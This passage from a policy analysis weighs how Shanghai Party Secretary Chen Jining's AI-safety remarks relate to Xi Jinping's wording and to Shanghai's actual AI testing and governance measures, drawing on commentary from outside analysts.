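Chen's wording seems to follow Xi's, but not the Initiative's in particular. His 2023 remarks came before the Initiative, so he could have drawn on it only through an early draft, and his later remarks are closest to the Shanghai Declaration and Xi's April session. The clearest case of his following Xi is from July 2026, when Xi told the conference that a global framework should make "this frontier technology better benefit humanity", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day Chen told Richard Sutton that they should cooperate so that AI, "as a frontier technology", could "better serve humanity", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Chen had talked about AI benefiting humanity since 2023, so only the phrase "frontier technology" is a sign of copying.

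Older Party language best explains the wording of the 2023 speech, and it also accounts for much of the Initiative's. The newsletter ChinaTalk found that China's approach to AI had shown "a lot of consistency since 2018", and that Xi's comments at the April session hit "many familiar notes". Because so many officials use the same stock phrases, a match between two of them is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other unless the wording is unusual.

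This is also a problem for the idea that Shanghai's practice shaped national policy, though that idea has some support. According to the Outlook Weekly article that Fudan University reproduced, Shanghai had passed China's first provincial-level regulation on the AI industry, and Xi told the city to sum up its successful experience and set an example for other regions. Li had also moved from Shanghai to become premier in March 2023, seven months before the Initiative. His 2021 speech in Shanghai included agile governance and new laws, which are in the Initiative but not in Chen's safety commitment. If Shanghai influenced the text, it more plausibly did so through Li than through Chen.

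Xi wanted Shanghai to sum up its experience in fostering companies that build large models. That is evidence that Beijing was learning from the city's industrial policy, but it is not much evidence about safety rules. The Initiative does not contain Chen's most unusual wording, which pairs "development and governance" with "openness and security".

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. The case for local influence would be much stronger if Shanghai documents from before August 2023 contained all four qualities or the phrase 智能向善, and drafting records showing that the central government had consulted Shanghai would nearly settle it. Speeches from the same months by the Party secretaries of Beijing and Guangdong, which also have large AI industries, would test the case for common Party language. If they too spoke of "technology for good" and coordinating openness with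 security, even Chen's less standard wording was ordinary. For 2025, an official use of "beneficial, safe, and fair" before 25 April would show that Xi, too, was repeating the phrase.

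## What have outside analysts made of it?

Outside analysts have written very little about Chen Jining's remarks on AI. Most commentary on the conference is about Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang or the event itself, and mentions Chen only as host, if at all. Concordia AI has followed his part most closely, but has mostly reported his words without interpreting them. Analysts have written much more about how to read Chinese leaders' statements on AI and about Shanghai's policies. This work suggests that Chen's language on safety was conventional for its time and had little visible effect on what the city did.

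### Comments on Chen himself

The most direct comment is in a footnote to *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who has written about Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote that Chen "seems to be very interested and involved in AI beyond WAIC" and might later take on a major role in AI policy. Sheehan admitted to not following elite politics closely. Four months later Chen was under investigation, so the prediction has almost certainly failed. The remark about Chen's interest may still be right, but Sheehan gave no examples that would let readers check it.

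Sheehan also noted that Chen, who chaired the 2026 opening, gave welcome remarks before Xi spoke, but not what he said in them.

The outline of Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) lists Chen's "very visible host duties" beside the question of whether the centre of AI policy is moving towards the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. That question concerns the city's influence more than Chen's opinions.

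Other analysts left Chen out of accounts where he might have appeared. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, Thome (2026) traced the event's history from 2018 and named the deputy mayor who first presented it to the press, but not Chen. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan discussed several members of the Politburo without naming Chen in the text.

This neglect is reasonable because, as Sheehan found, almost all of China's AI regulations come from central ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A city's Party Secretary can spend money and attract companies, but he doesn't write those rules. Sheehan's guide does mention Zhang Guoqing, who has since succeeded Chen in Shanghai, because Zhang represented China at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Zhang therefore started the job with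 more experience of AI diplomacy than Chen had in 2022.

### Concordia AI's reports

Concordia AI is based in Beijing and takes part in the conference it reports on. It hosted safety forums at the conference in 2024 and 2025, and worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to write a framework for managing severe AI risks. Its chief executive signed the scientists' statement of July 2025, along with Geoffrey Hinton. Concordia is therefore well placed to notice small changes, but it also has an interest in the conference taking safety seriously.

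Concordia AI's (2024) newsletter on the 2024 conference covered Chen's announcement of the Shanghai Declaration in half a sentence and promised a full analysis in the next issue. Most of the newsletter is about Concordia's own forum, where Zhuang Mudi, a less senior official who was a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, was more specific than Chen. Zhuang said the city would explore testing for large models and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. He also promised support for safety researchers.

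Concordia AI's later review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), described the declaration in one sentence, as a call to prevent hackers and terrorists from misusing AI. It gave much more weight to a meeting of the Party's Central Committee two weeks after the declaration, which called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia expected officials to carry out that instruction, although it couldn't tell how, and made no such prediction about the declaration.

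The declaration is a conference statement and doesn't commit the people who attended, but its status can confuse even specialists. Thome wrote of what its "signatories" agreed to, although the text lists none. Sheehan described an earlier attempt to make guests co-signatories, at China's World Internet Conference in 2014. The organisers pushed a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors in the middle of the night and told them that anyone who hadn't objected by morning would count as a co-signatory. They dropped the plan after foreign guests protested. Sheehan thought the Shanghai conference had handled such things far more smoothly.

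In its 2025 account of Chen's meeting with Hinton, Concordia AI noted that Chen is a Politburo member. The official summary did not mention loss of control of AI, but Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised it because he had spoken about it so much in public that week. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show how Chen replied or whether he agreed.

Concordia was more doubtful about the Action Plan that came out two days later. It welcomed the plan's support for joint safety testing and emergency procedures. But the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and nobody had publicly said which government bodies would carry it out or how. Concordia also found that Li Qiang's speech that morning, at least in the official summary, added little to what he had said about safety in 2024.

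A month before the conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it an "early litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety, and of whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were mixed. Shanghai's executive vice-mayor, Wu Wei, opened the conference's first plenary session on safety. The most concrete outcome was a revised set of voluntary promises by AI companies, with five new signatories joining the original 17. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the new version didn't define those risks and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots.

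### Two ways to read official language

On one reading, sentences like Chen's are standard phrases that commit nobody to anything. For example, when Li Qiang was asked at Davos in January 2024 what part China would play in governing AI, he mentioned the Shanghai conference and the city's expert committees on AI strategy and ethics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* noted that the committees already existed by 2019 and 2022, and concluded that Li had revealed no new policy. A foreign audience could still have taken his answer as news.

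The other reading is that small changes in order and wording guide officials and companies. Sheehan explained that people throughout the system quote Xi's speeches to advance their own goals, and that a link to his words helps in anything from a dispute over regulation to a large grant application. A phrase can therefore have effects even if Xi gave no instruction.

This second reading is much stronger for Xi than for Chen. An official in Beijing gains little by quoting the Party Secretary of Shanghai. A company in Shanghai might gain more, because local governments hand out office space, computing power and access to city leaders. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow of the Asia Society, says the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. AI safety isn't on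 that list, except where a failure might cause unrest. A company that knew this would have had good reason to pay more attention to Chen's promises on chips and computing power than to his promise on ethics.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that Xi had warned that AI could escape human control, citing his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan also found this line striking, but cautioned that Chinese officials have used "loss of control" to mean other things, such as industrial systems failing. Since even Xi's unusual phrase is ambiguous, we can't tell from Chen's general remarks about a safe and fair future which dangers he had in mind.

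### What Shanghai did

The best test of the two readings is what the city did about the safety commitment in Chen's 2023 speech. The city did act on standards. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reports that work on a national standard for testing large models began the day after the opening ceremony, where the organisers launched the testing centre. A Shanghai AI centre led the group working on the standard, which also included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and three other companies.

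The promise therefore had substance, but Chen's speech can't have caused these steps, because officials had already planned them. On the morning of the speech, Wenhui Bao (2023) reported that evaluation platforms and testing standards were expected at the conference. Neither reading fits this very well, since Chen seems to have been summarising work under way rather than just reciting a formula or giving new guidance.

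The city's main policy on large models is Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023). Five city bodies issued it on 20 October 2023 "with the agreement of city leaders" (经市领导同意), whom they did not name. The introduction mentions an "open, safe and innovative ecosystem" (开放安全创新生态), which recalls Chen's pairing of openness with *anquan*. But the first heading is about support for innovation, and the first measure under it offers special rewards for major achievements.

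*AI Safety in China #5*, published by Concordia AI in November 2023, compared this policy with one that Guangdong province issued a few weeks later. Shanghai called for a national-level centre to test models' capabilities, safety, ethics and compatibility. Guangdong's policy had several safety provisions that Shanghai's lacked, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, stricter supervision of riskier uses, and early warning of catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Concordia took the two policies as a sign that some officials were working on frontier risks, "though development remains the main emphasis".

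That judgement applies to both places, so it doesn't single out Shanghai. But the comparison counts against the idea that Chen's speech had moved safety up the city's agenda. Three months after he promised to help improve safety rules, Shanghai published a policy with fewer of them than Guangdong's. The testing centre is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a centre that measures capabilities and compatibility is useful to companies whether or not they care about safety.

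Later evidence is mixed. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, but Concordia had seen no news of its activity by early 2025. The conference held 10 forums on safety and governance out of 133 in 2023, 15 out of 107 in 2024, and 16 in 2025. The event officially became a meeting on governance in 2024, so that decision probably contributed more to the increase that year than anything Chen said.

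By 2026 Shanghai had become important for testing AI, mainly through the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which dates from 2020, two years before Chen arrived. Triolo, also of the Asia Society, described the laboratory as perhaps China's most technically capable body for evaluating advanced models, but found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to companies' models before release. The compulsory checks come from national rules of July 2023, which require developers of public chatbots to get approval from both provincial and central internet regulators. These regulators mostly test for forbidden content, discrimination and similar concerns.

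### Xi's 2026 speech as a yardstick

Xi's 2026 conference speech, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance" (Xi 2026, *Full text*), is a later standard for comparison. Xi spent much of it appealing to developing countries, but the second of his four main points was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he returned to risk near the end with the line about loss of control.

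Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina forum that safety used to "stay at the bottom of leader commentaries" or receive a "dutiful nod" in a list of governance topics. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful" change in how prominently Xi mentioned "inherent and secondary" risks. Inherent risks come from flaws in a model or its training data, and secondary risks are the wider harms that its use or misuse can cause. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) dates the change slightly earlier, to a speech to scientists on 8 July. Trivium summed up Xi's new tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

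Rebecca Arcesati, who identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of AI "loss of control", was more cautious about what it meant. Xi had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general. Arcesati thought it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended, the outcome many safety researchers fear most. "Controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

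Two attendees of the same conference disagreed about how much had changed. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities. Both may be right, since Triolo was mostly describing researchers, and Graylin regulators and companies.

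Chen's 2023 speech closely fits Lu's older pattern, because safety came in its last commitment. The summaries of his 2025 meeting are too short for the order of topics to mean much, but his remarks on safety there were just as general. Neither Lu nor Arcesati was writing about Chen, and Lu was generalising about leaders' remarks rather than counting them. Position alone is also an unreliable guide to priority. Lu took a place at the bottom as a sign of low priority, while Sheehan thought it significant that Xi chose to mention loss of control so close to the end. Safety looks like a low priority in Chen's 2023 speech because the passage on it was short and general as well as last.

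Analyses of China's wider AI policy also help explain why Li Qiang offered laws and supervision in 2021 while Chen offered softer tools in 2023. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy moves in cycles between control and growth, depending on how strong the leadership thinks the country's technology and economy are. Li spoke during the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, while Chen spoke after ChatGPT had revealed what Sheehan called an "alarming gap" with the United States, which led China's leaders to reconsider how tightly to control the industry. Lu explained the 2026 change in a similar way, saying that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention once they came close to the frontier. If this is right, Chen's 2023 promise was mild more because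 of when he made it than because of his own view of the risks.
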